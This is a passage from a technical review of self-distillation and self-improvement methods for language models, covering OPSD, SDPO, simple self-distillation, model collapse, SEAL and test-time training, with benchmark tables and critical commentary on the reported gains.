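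On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), from *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), uses the worked solutions that mathematical datasets often include. The teacher's prompt contains the problem, the reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The student's prompt contains only the problem, and the teacher scores the student's answer as in SDPO. The teacher's weights stay frozen at their initial values, which Zhao and colleagues found more stable.

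They trained three Qwen3 models and tested them on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and one Harvard–MIT tournament. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO, best checkpoint | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
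| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

Picking the best checkpoint by its test score inflates the results of both GRPO and OPSD. At a fixed 100 steps, OPSD improved the smallest model by 5.4 points but the other two by only 0.2 and 1.6, and the contests are short enough that a point is about one problem. The reduction in computation is clearer, since OPSD needed one answer of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO sampled eight of up to 16,000. Most GRPO groups were also entirely right or entirely wrong, so they provided no training signal.

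### Style drift

Privileged context gives the teacher the answer, but it also changes how the teacher writes. Training passes both differences on to the student. For example, SDFT students copied odd phrases from their teacher.

In OPSD, Zhao and colleagues compared mathematical tokens, such as numerals and operators, with style tokens, the connecting words in a chain of reasoning. They found that style tokens could have a much higher divergence, so the training signal came largely from phrasing. They therefore cap the contribution of each candidate token. If the teacher gives a connecting word a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.1, the word contributes $0.6 \ln 6 \approx 1.08$ to the teacher-first divergence. A numeral with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 contributes about 0.23. A cap of 0.3 reduces the word's contribution to 0.3 and leaves the numeral's unchanged. A capped term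 is constant, so it no longer affects the weight updates.

Without the cap, Qwen3-1.7B's performance on one year of the AIME declined during training. The cap prevented this decline, but it also blocks a mathematical correction if the teacher and student disagree strongly enough.

Showing the teacher the correct solution may also suppress self-correction, because a student that copies the teacher's probabilities learns to stop when it should check its work. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a frozen Qwen3-8B teacher the correct solutions to contest problems and had it score wrong answers. The teacher assigned an average probability of 94.5% to stopping where a wrong answer ended, but only 22.0% to words such as "Wait" where a student had started to reconsider.

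SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. In one chemistry example, the GRPO model used 5,549 tokens, wrote "Wait" 25 times and chose the wrong option, while the SDPO model got the question right in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues reasonably count this as more efficient reasoning, but training that shortens answers could also remove checks that harder problems need. Wang and colleagues found that applying SDPO to the chain of thought as well as the answer helped with tool use, where reasoning is short and follows a fixed format. It hurt in maths and science, where answers became longer and less certain.

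The layout of the teacher's prompt can matter as much as its content. Yin and colleagues moved the same solution from the user's message to the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had already written it. With a teacher that improved during training, this raised Qwen3-8B's final accuracy from 56.2% to 66.0% and Qwen3-1.7B's from 12.2% to 26.9%. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, for models of 0.6 to 8 billion weights, the teacher's signal depended on its whole prompt and on whether teacher and student reasoned in compatible modes. OPSD improved reasoning only under narrow conditions. Otherwise, it made answers longer without a benefit, caused a lasting decline, or led to collapse. The signal at individual tokens did not predict how well the trained model would perform.

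### Renewing the teacher

A frozen teacher cannot use anything the student learns. Yin and colleagues therefore replaced the teacher after every update, using the new weights for both the next student and the next teacher. They call this Dynamic Co-Evolution, and their runs lasted up to 200 updates. A second objective limits the length of answers. The model writes shorter versions of its own answers, and training uses a shorter version only if a checker confirms that its final answer is correct.

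The table below shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on four maths contests during training with both objectives. The gain per update is the average since the previous row.

| Updates | Accuracy (%) | Gain per update (points) | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5 | – | 3,922 |
| 10 | 23.5 | 0.40 | 5,016 |
| 20 | 33.8 | 1.02 | 7,064 |
| 30 | 46.7 | 1.29 | 10,759 |
| 50 | 61.3 | 0.73 | 15,959 |
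| 100 | 66.0 | 0.09 | 17,561 |
| 150 | 65.1 | −0.02 | 18,057 |
| 200 | 64.6 | −0.01 | 18,225 |

Gains grew for the first 30 updates, as expected if each improvement helped produce the next, then shrank and stopped after 100 updates. With a frozen teacher, the same method peaked at 41.0%, so the student's progress did improve later teaching. The teacher also changed as intended. Over 200 updates, its probability of stopping after a wrong answer fell from 90% to 41%, and its probability of continuing with a word like "Wait" rose from 33% to 77%.

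However, the untrained models could already achieve most of this gain by reasoning at length before answering. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode for this, but Yin and colleagues trained and tested with it switched off. With it on, the untrained 8-billion-weight model scored 62.1%, using answers of about 18,100 tokens. Training raised the model's score with thinking mode off from 19.5% to about four points above that. The 4-billion model ended two points above its original thinking-mode score, and the 1.7-billion model ended ten points below its own.

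The method did better on Gemma-4-12B, a model from a different family. Accuracy rose from 56.2% to 63.6% while answers stayed the same length, so longer reasoning cannot explain the gain. Here too, accuracy peaked at 100 updates and then declined slightly.

Smaller models were less stable. Without the objective for shorter answers, Qwen3-4B fell from 60.0% after 50 updates to 49.6% after 200. Qwen3-1.7B reached 26.9% with both objectives, then fell to 1.5% by update 200, when its answers ran to the length limit. The feedback loop that taught the models to keep checking could evidently also cause these overlong answers.

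Other experiments gave conflicting results on how quickly to update the teacher. The table shows accuracy in per cent for different update schedules, and figures are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Frozen | Moving average | Renewed every update | Renewed every ten updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues, programming | 48.8 | 49.3 | 36.1 | – |
| Yin and colleagues, contest maths | 41.0 | 65.4 | 66.0 | 63.5 |
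| Wang and colleagues, five benchmarks after maths training | 71.9 | 65.3 | – | 72.9 |

With the moving averages, the teacher moved 1% of the way to the student after each update in the first experiment, 70% in the second and 5% in the third. Renewing the teacher at every update made SDPO's training diverge, yet it worked best for Yin and colleagues. One possible reason is that their teacher always had a verified solution in its prompt to guide it, while an SDPO teacher may have only an error message. But the experiments also used different tasks, losses and prompts, so the cause is uncertain. Yin and colleagues ran each schedule only once and warn against reading much into small differences. Even so, renewing the teacher only every 30 updates gave 60.0%, so a few renewals brought most of the benefit.

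*RISE* (2026), short for *Recursive Improvement via Self-Extrapolating Policy Distillation*, also aims for recursive improvement, but by distilling from an extrapolation of the model's own policy.

### Forgetting over several tasks

After training Qwen3-8B on programming, Hübotter and colleagues tested it on instruction following, writing and general knowledge. Its average score fell from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO and to 41.8% with GRPO, so the model forgot slightly less with SDPO. Wang and colleagues got a very different result when they trained a model on maths, science, tool use and programming in turn.

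SDPO with a frozen teacher learned faster than GRPO at first, reaching 56.4% in maths and 65.7% in science, compared with GRPO's 44.7% and 56.4%. By the end of the sequence, its maths score had dropped to 34.4%, close to the original model's 32.7%, and its tool-use score had fallen to 9.9%, from 48.9% before any training. With a teacher that moved 5% towards the student at each update, the model's scores collapsed after the third task and stayed near zero. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

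Training with SDPO on a single task, maths, lowered accuracy on logic puzzles from 81.6% to 74.5% and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 62.9% to 58.7%. GRPO lowered neither score by more than a point. Accuracy fell most on tasks moderately similar to the training task, while it mostly improved on very similar and very different tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the moderately similar tasks are close enough for training to affect them but too different to benefit.

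Their explanation builds on the claim in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model. Suppose the original model gives two correct answers a probability of 0.25 each and a wrong answer 0.5. The closest policy that is always right gives each correct answer 0.5, at a KL divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ from the original. A teacher with one of the correct answers in its prompt might give that answer 0.9 and the other 0.1. This policy is also always right, but its divergence is 1.06. The extra 0.37 comes from preferring one correct answer to the other and adds no accuracy. Wang and colleagues prove that such an excess arises whenever the teacher's target differs from the closest policy with the same success rate. Their explanation also depends on the assumption that this excess causes forgetting, though SDPO did change the model's weights and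 answers more than GRPO did.

They tested two fixes on models trained only on maths. The first updates the teacher at intervals and freezes it in between, which avoids passing on the small fluctuations from each training update. With the unstable 5% moving average, the mean score on five benchmarks was 65.3%. An equivalent partial update of the teacher every ten training updates raised it to 71.8%. Replacing the teacher completely every ten updates raised it to 72.9%, one point higher than keeping the teacher frozen throughout.

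The second repair mixes the trained weights with the original ones. Keeping half of the change in the weights, and only its strongest components, brought the logic score back up from 74.5% to 79.4% and GPQA from 58.7% to 61.6%. The AIME score fell from 56.4% to 50.2%, still above GRPO's 44.7%. These comparisons do not test whether either repair would prevent the collapse over four tasks.

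## Training on unchecked outputs and the risk of model collapse

SDFT, SDPO and OPSD all depend on something the model did not produce, such as an expert answer, a test result or a worked solution. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that uses none of these. Simple self-distillation (SSD) fine-tunes a model on its own answers to programming problems, right or wrong. Accuracy rose in all six models tested. This is surprising because other researchers have found that repeated training on model-generated data makes models worse, an effect called model collapse.

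### How simple self-distillation works

The Apple researchers had the model write one answer to each of about 10,000 competitive-programming problems. They discarded only empty answers and one-line stubs, and did not run any of the programs. They then trained the model on the remaining answers with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

The important choice is how to sample the answers. The temperature $T$ changes each token's probability by raising it to the power $1/T$ and then rescaling the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 2, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.67 and 0.33, so higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. Truncation removes unlikely tokens. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the researchers used a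 temperature of 1.6, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.8.

Let $p$ be the original model's distribution at some position and $S$ the set of tokens that survive truncation. Fine-tuning pushes the model towards

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_{u \in S} p(u)^{1/T}} \quad \text{for } v \in S,$$

and towards zero for every other token. With a temperature of 1 and no truncation, $q$ equals $p$. A model that writes `for` 70% of the time at some position would then train on samples with `for` in that position 70% of the time, and the expected change in its weights would be zero. SSD's training signal therefore comes entirely from the sampling settings.

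### Locks and forks

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", such as the value after `if n ==`, only one token is right, but the model spreads some probability over many wrong ones. At a "fork", such as the first line of a function, several tokens could each begin a good solution. Lowering the temperature prevents mistakes at locks but reduces variety at forks, so the model tries the same approach at most of them. Raising the temperature has the opposite effects.

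Truncation affects locks, where one token is right, differently from forks, where several are workable. Suppose the right token at a lock has a probability of 0.85, and three workable tokens at a fork have probabilities of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.15. In both cases, the remaining 0.15 is spread thinly over poor choices. At a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.8 keeps only the right token at the lock, so its target probability becomes 1. At the fork, it keeps all three workable tokens, with target probabilities of 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18. A temperature above 1 would bring those three probabilities closer together.

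Small reductions in error at each lock add up over a whole program. With 50 locks and a 1% chance of error at each, 61% of programs have no mistake at any lock. Reducing the chance of error to 0.1% raises that to 95%.

Adjusting the original model's temperature did not produce the same gain. Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored 41.3% to 43.5% on LiveCodeBench across the temperatures tested, compared with 55.3% after SSD. The trained model also assigned less probability to unlikely tokens, and raising its temperature gave it more usable options.

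In a stress test, the researchers sampled training answers at a temperature of 2 without truncation. About 62% contained no extractable code, and some turned into multilingual gibberish partway through. Training on these answers still raised accuracy from 42.4% to 48.1%. The higher figure is the best result from 100 combinations of checkpoint and temperature, 62 of which beat the original model. The gain evidently did not depend mainly on correct programs. However, this result fits the theory less well than the main experiment does. The theory implies that, without truncation, a perfectly trained student acts like the original model at a higher temperature, but the original model never came close to 48.1% at any temperature tested.

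### Results by model and difficulty

The table shows accuracy before and after SSD on 131 LiveCodeBench problems, in per cent.

| Model | Pass@1, all | Pass@1, hard | Pass@5, all | Pass@5, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 → 16.2 | 0.0 → 1.6 | 23.0 → 24.0 | 0.8 → 3.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 → 41.5 | 10.5 → 16.2 | 41.0 → 56.8 | 16.5 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 → 55.3 | 18.3 → 33.6 | 53.5 → 71.6 | 31.1 → 54.1 |
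| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 → 57.8 | 29.7 → 33.8 | 67.5 → 71.4 | 45.8 → 53.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 → 68.2 | 41.5 → 46.7 | 76.7 → 80.2 | 59.7 → 65.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 → 74.4 | 57.8 → 59.5 | 86.1 → 88.0 | 73.7 → 77.7 |

Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained 6.5 points on easy problems, 14.2 on medium ones and 15.3 on hard ones. In all four Qwen models, pass@5 rose more than pass@1, so SSD did not simply make them repeat their most likely answer. In the other two models, pass@1 rose more. GPT-OSS-20B's overall gain of 5.3 points is doubtful, because its score rose by no more than 3.3 points at any difficulty level.

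The two 30-billion-parameter models largely kept their abilities outside competitive programming, but smaller models lost some. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on writing shell scripts fell from 47.5% to 31.7%. Llama's score on one year of the AIME fell from 4.7% to 0.3%, partly because it often answered maths questions with a block of code.

Zhang and colleagues ran SSD for only one round, so they did not test what happens when the improved model writes the next set of training answers.

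### Why repeated training can cause collapse

Shumailov and co-authors brought model collapse to wide attention in a 2024 *Nature* paper. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they showed that training indiscriminately on generated content causes "irreversible defects", in which rare events disappear and the model's behaviour narrows. *SynthSentry* (2026) recounts later reports of collapse in image generators, code models and language models.

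A normal distribution shows how variety disappears. Start with a variance of 1, draw 100 samples and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood. Then draw 100 samples from the new distribution, fit another, and so on. The fitted mean always lies at the centre of its own samples, so the samples are slightly closer to it, on average, than to the true mean. The expected variance is therefore 99/100 of the previous one. After 100 generations, it is

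$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

At that variance, if the mean has not moved, fewer than one in a million samples fall at least three original standard deviations from the mean in either direction, compared with about 1 in 370 originally. A few runs keep a wide spread and raise the average, so variance in the median run falls further, to about 13% of its original value. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when computing the variance keeps the average at its original level, but the median still falls to about 36%.

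The outcome changes if each generation adds its samples to the existing data instead of replacing them. Gerstgrasser and co-authors found in 2024 that keeping the original data in this way limits the damage. In the example, the 100 original samples stay in the pool, each new generation adds 100 more, and the next fit uses all of them. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its sampling error matters less. Expected variance after 100 generations is then

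$$\prod_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - \frac{1}{100\,t^2}\right) \approx 0.98.$$

In 2025, Barzilai and Shamir showed that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions, according to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026). Stability also depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the training set grows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, though enough fresh data can prevent it. In experiments with diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the distribution gradually spread out when 10% of each round's data was fresh but stayed stable when 90% was.

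*Context Collapse* also describes a stricter theoretical result, in which synthetic data making up as little as 0.1% of a training set can stop a model's generalisation from improving. Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) judges collapse by comparing a model's error with that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. A model can therefore collapse without getting worse from one round to the next, if natural data would have made it much better.

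### Repeating self-distillation

SSD reduces the probability that a model gives to poor tokens. Once the first round has removed much of this probability, later rounds have less to correct and can start to remove useful options. In the fork example, the three workable tokens have probabilities of 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18 after one perfectly fitted round. The first two add up to 0.82, so a second round with a top-p of 0.8 removes the third, and the model loses a valid approach to the problem. A higher sampling temperature can slow this loss, but it also makes weak choices more likely.

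*SPECTRUM* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated unchecked self-distillation for five rounds with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small programming model. In each round, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 291 tasks, trained on all of them and then wrote the programs for the next round. With ordinary sampling, pass@1 on separate test tasks rose from 37.9% to 41.5%, but pass@64 fell from 72.0% to 70.4%. The average number of structurally different correct programs in 64 attempts fell from 12.8 to 8.5.

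Most of this loss would not have shown up in pass@k alone. A model that solves a task in half of its attempts has the same pass@k whether it writes one correct program repeatedly or ten different ones, so the rise in pass@5 after SSD does not directly measure how many different solutions a model can write.

Long and colleagues also tried settings close to those of SSD, with a temperature of 1.5. These kept more variety than ordinary sampling: the number of different correct programs in 16 attempts fell from 4.0 to 3.7, rather than to 3.1. But pass@1 fell by about two points over the five rounds. The test used one small model, one training run and the same evaluation temperature for every method, so it does not rule out that several rounds of SSD could help larger models.

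Their own method uses 50 reference solutions to decide which parts of the model's internal representations to weaken while it writes training programs. The model returns to its normal weights before training. After five rounds, it still produced 11.5 different correct programs in 64 attempts, and pass@1 had risen to 40.3%. The 50 solutions never change, but they come from outside the model.

*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) runs a related method for up to 20 rounds. The model receives only a topic, such as "Abstract Algebra", and writes its own questions, reasoning and answers. As in OPSD, the student then learns from a teacher, which is a copy of the model with the self-made solution in its prompt. Unlike SSD, the method includes checks. The model must reach the same answer again in a fresh context and after rewording the question, and training skips questions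 that the student already answers consistently. These checks cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

Each round starts from the previous round's weights and uses new questions. The table shows accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU for Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, with its thinking mode off.

| Rounds | Accuracy (%) | Gain per round since previous row (points) |
|---|---|---|
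| 0 | 37.5 | – |
| 3 | 43.1 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 47.7 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 46.2 | −0.3 |
| 20 | 46.2 | 0.0 |

Accuracy did not collapse over the twenty rounds, but the gains did not compound. Twenty rounds was also a small amount of training, because each used only about 285 samples. Sick and colleagues needed the benchmark's correct answers to see that seven rounds worked best, and they leave a stopping rule that needs no labels to future work. With thinking mode on, self-training raised MMLU accuracy by only 1.2 points from 69.9%, although accuracy on school-level maths problems rose from 72.7% to 80.9%.

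The checks helped, but MMLU accuracy still rose from 37.5% to 42.7% without them. Gradual updates to the teacher mattered more, since replacing it with the current student after every training step left accuracy at 38.1%. When the researchers switched off the checks and made 75% of the self-generated answers wrong, the model still reached 40.8%, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the same data reduced accuracy to 33.1%. The teacher uses an answer as a hint and can give it little weight if it seems implausible, but supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy it.

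### Filtering between rounds

*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) builds on SSD by having the model write several solutions and filter them through verification before fine-tuning. Whether another round of training helps can depend on how strong the filter is. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to write complete video games and kept only those that launched without errors. After initial training on 111 reference projects, 8.8% of the model's games launched without errors when tested on types of game it had not trained on. Three rounds of self-training raised this to 13.6%, then 30.9%, then 42.2%.

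A more lenient check accepted 887 of 888 games from the initial model, but only 73 of them launched cleanly. Training on the same number of games chosen by this check gave a launch rate of 8.6%, so the first round's gain disappeared.

The researchers also tested whether a better model produces better training data. They repeated the first round with the same number of accepted games, but took the games from a later model. The launch rate reached 22.4% instead of 13.6%. This is direct evidence of a recursive gain, because the same number of examples produced a larger improvement when they came from the improved model. The gain depends on an outside check, and the experiment covers only three rounds.

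The setup also protected against collapse. Each round kept the reference projects and retrained from the original base model, so changes to the weights could not build up across rounds. *SIGMA* (2026) treats retraining from the base model as a separate experimental condition from true recursion, in which each generation inherits the previous one's weights.

In a second experiment, on programming problems with hidden tests, Zhou and colleagues varied the share of correct programs in a training set of fixed size. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points when every program was correct and by 3.6 points when half were. Rejecting three quarters of the correct programs made almost no difference, as long as enough remained to fill the training set. A filter that discards many correct answers can therefore work better than one that lets wrong answers through.

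## SEAL and models that write their own training data

SSD trains a model on whatever answers it writes. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a more ambitious method that teaches a model to write text that is good to learn from. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which is either training text or a choice of training settings. A copy of the model trains using the self-edit and takes a test, and SEAL uses the scores to train the original model to write better self-edits. MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* compares self-edits to the study sheets that students write before an exam.

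### The two loops

The inner loop applies one self-edit. The outer loop uses reinforcement learning to make the model better at writing them. In the experiment on learning facts, they work like this:

```
# Inner loop: try one self-edit on a temporary copy
function try_edit(model, passage, edit, questions):
    copy = clone(model)
    train copy on passage + edit
    return accuracy of copy on questions    # passage not in the prompt

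# Outer loop: learn to write better self-edits
repeat for 2 rounds:
    winners = empty list
    for each of 50 passages and its questions:
        edits = 5 self-edits sampled from model
        score each edit by the average of 3 runs of try_edit
        add (passage, best edit) to winners
    fine-tune model on winners
```

The inner loop uses LoRA, a technique that keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small add-on for each chosen weight matrix. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, a typical add-on has 256,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16 million in the matrix itself.

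Write $C$ for the passage, $\tau$ for its questions and $e$ for a self-edit. The outer loop tries to maximize the expected reward

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid C)}\big[r(e, \tau, \theta)\big].$$

Unusually, the reward depends on the model's own weights $\theta$, because a copy of the current model has to learn from the self-edit. A self-edit that helped an earlier version may not help the current one, so each round needs new self-edits and new scores.

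Zweiger and colleagues tried GRPO for the outer loop and found it unstable. They used a simpler algorithm that gives the best of the five self-edits a reward of 1 and the others 0. Self-edits with a reward of 0 drop out of the update. If $e_i^*$ is the best self-edit for passage $C_i$, the gradient is approximately proportional to

$$\sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(e_i^* \mid C_i).$$

The outer loop therefore amounts to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the 50 winners out of 250 self-edits.

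One passage in the paper describes how the Trio, a people of southern Suriname, map their land with GPS devices. Before any reinforcement learning, the model wrote two general implications of the passage. A copy of the model trained on them left one of three questions blank, named the wrong tribe in answer to another and got only the third right. After two outer rounds of reinforcement learning, the model wrote ten implications, and the copy trained on those answered all three questions correctly.

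None of the ten implications mentions the Trio, so the copy probably learned the name from the passage, which is also in the training text. Some of the implications concern illegal mining, roads and dams, which the passage does not mention. The reward can penalize such additions only if they lead to wrong answers.

### Learning facts from text

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Zweiger and colleagues either trained a separate copy of the model on each of 200 new passages or trained one model on all 200. They then tested the model on 974 questions about the passages, without showing it the passages during the test. The table gives accuracy in per cent from the June 2025 version of the paper.

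| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage + implications from untrained Qwen | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage + implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL, after two outer rounds | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing, so the rewriting matters. SEAL's widely noted lead over data from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, was only about seven questions out of 974 on single passages. With 200 passages, implications written by GPT-4.1 produced worse results than those written by the Qwen model before SEAL training, the reverse of the single-passage result. The comparison therefore doesn't firmly establish which model writes better training data.

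The instruction at the top of the prompt made at least as much difference as the reinforcement learning. The next table shows single-passage accuracy with five instructions.

| Instruction | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7 | 43.7 | 47.0 |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 |
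| Rewrite the passage in several ways | 49.4 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| Turn the passage into questions and answers | 37.3 | 42.8 | 48.7 |

Before any reinforcement learning, a model told to rewrite the passage scored 49.4%, higher than after two rounds of SEAL with the standard instruction. Asking for a long list worked nearly as well. In the main experiment, the model may therefore have largely learned to write more. Reinforcement learning still helped with every instruction. The paper reports gains of roughly 6 to 11 points in all cases, but its figures show only 2.5 points for the long list.

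Scoring a self-edit takes a lot of compute because it requires training and testing a model. Each trial takes 30 to 45 seconds, whereas a checker for maths answers may only need to compare two strings. One outer round involves 750 trials and takes about six hours on two H100 chips.

### Choosing training settings for puzzles

The second experiment used puzzles from ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The self-edit was a short list of settings, such as whether to create extra examples by rotating or flipping the grids, what learning rate to use and how many times to go through the data.

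A small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained for one outer round on 11 puzzles, with 15 self-edits for each. It then wrote five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles. Of these 40 self-edits, 72.5% led to a correct solution, up from 20% before reinforcement learning. With the examples in its prompt and no weight updates, the model solved none of the puzzles.

Zweiger and colleagues picked puzzles that this model could solve with well-chosen settings, and it solved all eight with a single human-designed configuration. The experiment shows that the model can learn to choose workable settings from a menu, but not that it can find better settings than people can.

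### Forgetting

Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on continual learning by giving the model eight passages in a row. For each passage, the model wrote a self-edit and updated its weights, and the researchers then retested it on all the earlier passages. Accuracy on those passages gradually declined but did not collapse completely.

This is unsurprising, since the reward depends only on the current passage and the inner loop uses supervised fine-tuning, which tends to cause more forgetting than on-policy training. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalizing self-edits that lower scores on earlier passages, and a method like SDFT could replace the inner loop's fine-tuning. In VentureBeat's *Self-improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL*, Pari suggested that future versions could learn to write reward functions as well as training data, because reinforcement learning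 seems to cause less forgetting.

### How close SEAL comes to recursion

Ordinary self-training makes a model better at a task, while SEAL trains the model to produce its own updates, called self-edits, which is closer to what "recursive" means. Training on implications that the original model drew from a passage raised accuracy by 6.2 points over training on the passage alone. Implications written after two outer rounds raised it by 13.5 points over the same baseline. Longer self-edits also mean more training, so the comparison is not perfectly matched, but the updates themselves did get better.

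The gains do not compound, however. SEAL discards each temporary copy after its test, so nothing the copy learned helps the model write the next self-edit. The gains also shrink quickly. With the rewriting instruction, they fell from 5.9 points in the first outer round to 0.3 in the second.

People also decide most of the process in advance, including the instruction, both training algorithms and the questions. Every training passage needs questions with known answers, which rules out most text. Zweiger and colleagues suggest the model could write its own questions while it can still see the passage, but a misreading could then affect both the self-edit and the test.

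*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) removed one of these restrictions by letting the model, Qwen3-8B, write its own instructions for creating training data and choose settings such as the learning rate. Without a record of earlier attempts, the model did about as well as with SEAL's standard instruction. With an archive of the best and worst instructions so far, it did better, peaking at 45.1%, still below the 50.3% reached with the human-written rewriting instruction.

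The archive started with four instructions from SEAL, including the two that had worked best, so the model could read good examples but failed to improve on them. The model's instructions also quickly became similar, and the archive could speed this up. Cheong and colleagues suggest explicitly rewarding novelty. In this experiment, giving the model more freedom to choose an update strategy did not produce a better one than people had already found.

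### Learning after deployment

SEAL's inner loop is a form of test-time training, which updates a model's weights while it is in use, based on its current task. Chen and colleagues sort methods of learning after deployment by how long the results last. A revised answer disappears when the task ends, a test-time update lasts for a session, and changes to the harness can accumulate indefinitely.

Most recent work on test-time training uses the text itself as the training signal, so it needs no self-edits or questions. The model reads part of a long document, predicts each next token, and adjusts some of its weights to reduce its errors before it reads on. These weights, called "fast weights", carry information from earlier in the document, so the model does not have to look back at every earlier token each time it writes a new one.

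*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) also trains the model beforehand so that its starting weights are easy to update in this way. In tests with 3-billion-parameter models, the method benefited as much from longer contexts as standard attention did, even though standard attention looks back at every token. It also ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), from ByteDance and Peking University, adds fast weights to existing models by reusing one of the matrices in each layer, so the models don't have to be retrained from scratch.

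These methods are more a substitute for a long context than for lasting memory. Consolidation means permanently moving information from the context into the weights, and *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) pursues it as a form of continual learning. SEAL's run on 200 passages, an early example, raised accuracy from 32.7% to 43.8%, but the model still got more than half of the questions wrong.

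An agent can also save notes, documents or reusable code in external memory and search them later, instead of updating its weights. Adding a fact to a file cannot erase an earlier ability, but the agent has to find the right note and fit it in its context window.

### Do agents need to learn in their weights?

In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that the lack of continual learning is a "huge bottleneck". He thinks large companies have not rebuilt their work around language models because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, rather than because their management is stodgy. An employee improves through experience and feedback, while a model starts each session with the same abilities.

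*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) reproduces parts of a later essay about AI companies training models in advance on particular skills, such as using Excel. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not imminent if they won't. But advance training could still be worthwhile in the years before models can learn on the job. Patel expects continual learning to arrive gradually, with human-level ability taking another five to ten years, so he does not expect the first company to make progress on it to gain a runaway lead.

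The researcher Nathan Lambert thinks models don't have to learn as people do. The personal blog post *do we need models to be continuous learners?* summarises his comparison with a Boeing 747, which flies without imitating a bird. An agent with fixed weights might behave much like one that had learned from its past work if it could read complete notes on all of that work before each task.

For facts, the evidence so far favours context and memory. Having the right article in the prompt worked slightly better than SDFT, and a database search sometimes beat Synapse's updated models on exact figures. But both advantages depend on the search finding the right document and the model using it. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) cites benchmarks on which models failed to use information already in their context. Those benchmarks date from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how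 often the newest models fail this way.

Weight updates look more useful for learning skills. On hard programming problems, SDPO was more likely to find a solution than a long conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. SEAL's ARC result also suggests this, although the researchers chose those puzzles because weight updates could solve them. Both experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and neither tested the case Patel has in mind, an agent that learns a job over weeks.

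Weight updates would also be harder to deploy. Pari told VentureBeat that updating a model's weights while it is in use would require new systems infrastructure, and Zweiger told MIT News that fully deployed self-adapting models are "still far off".

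## Absolute Zero, R-Zero and self-play on self-made problems

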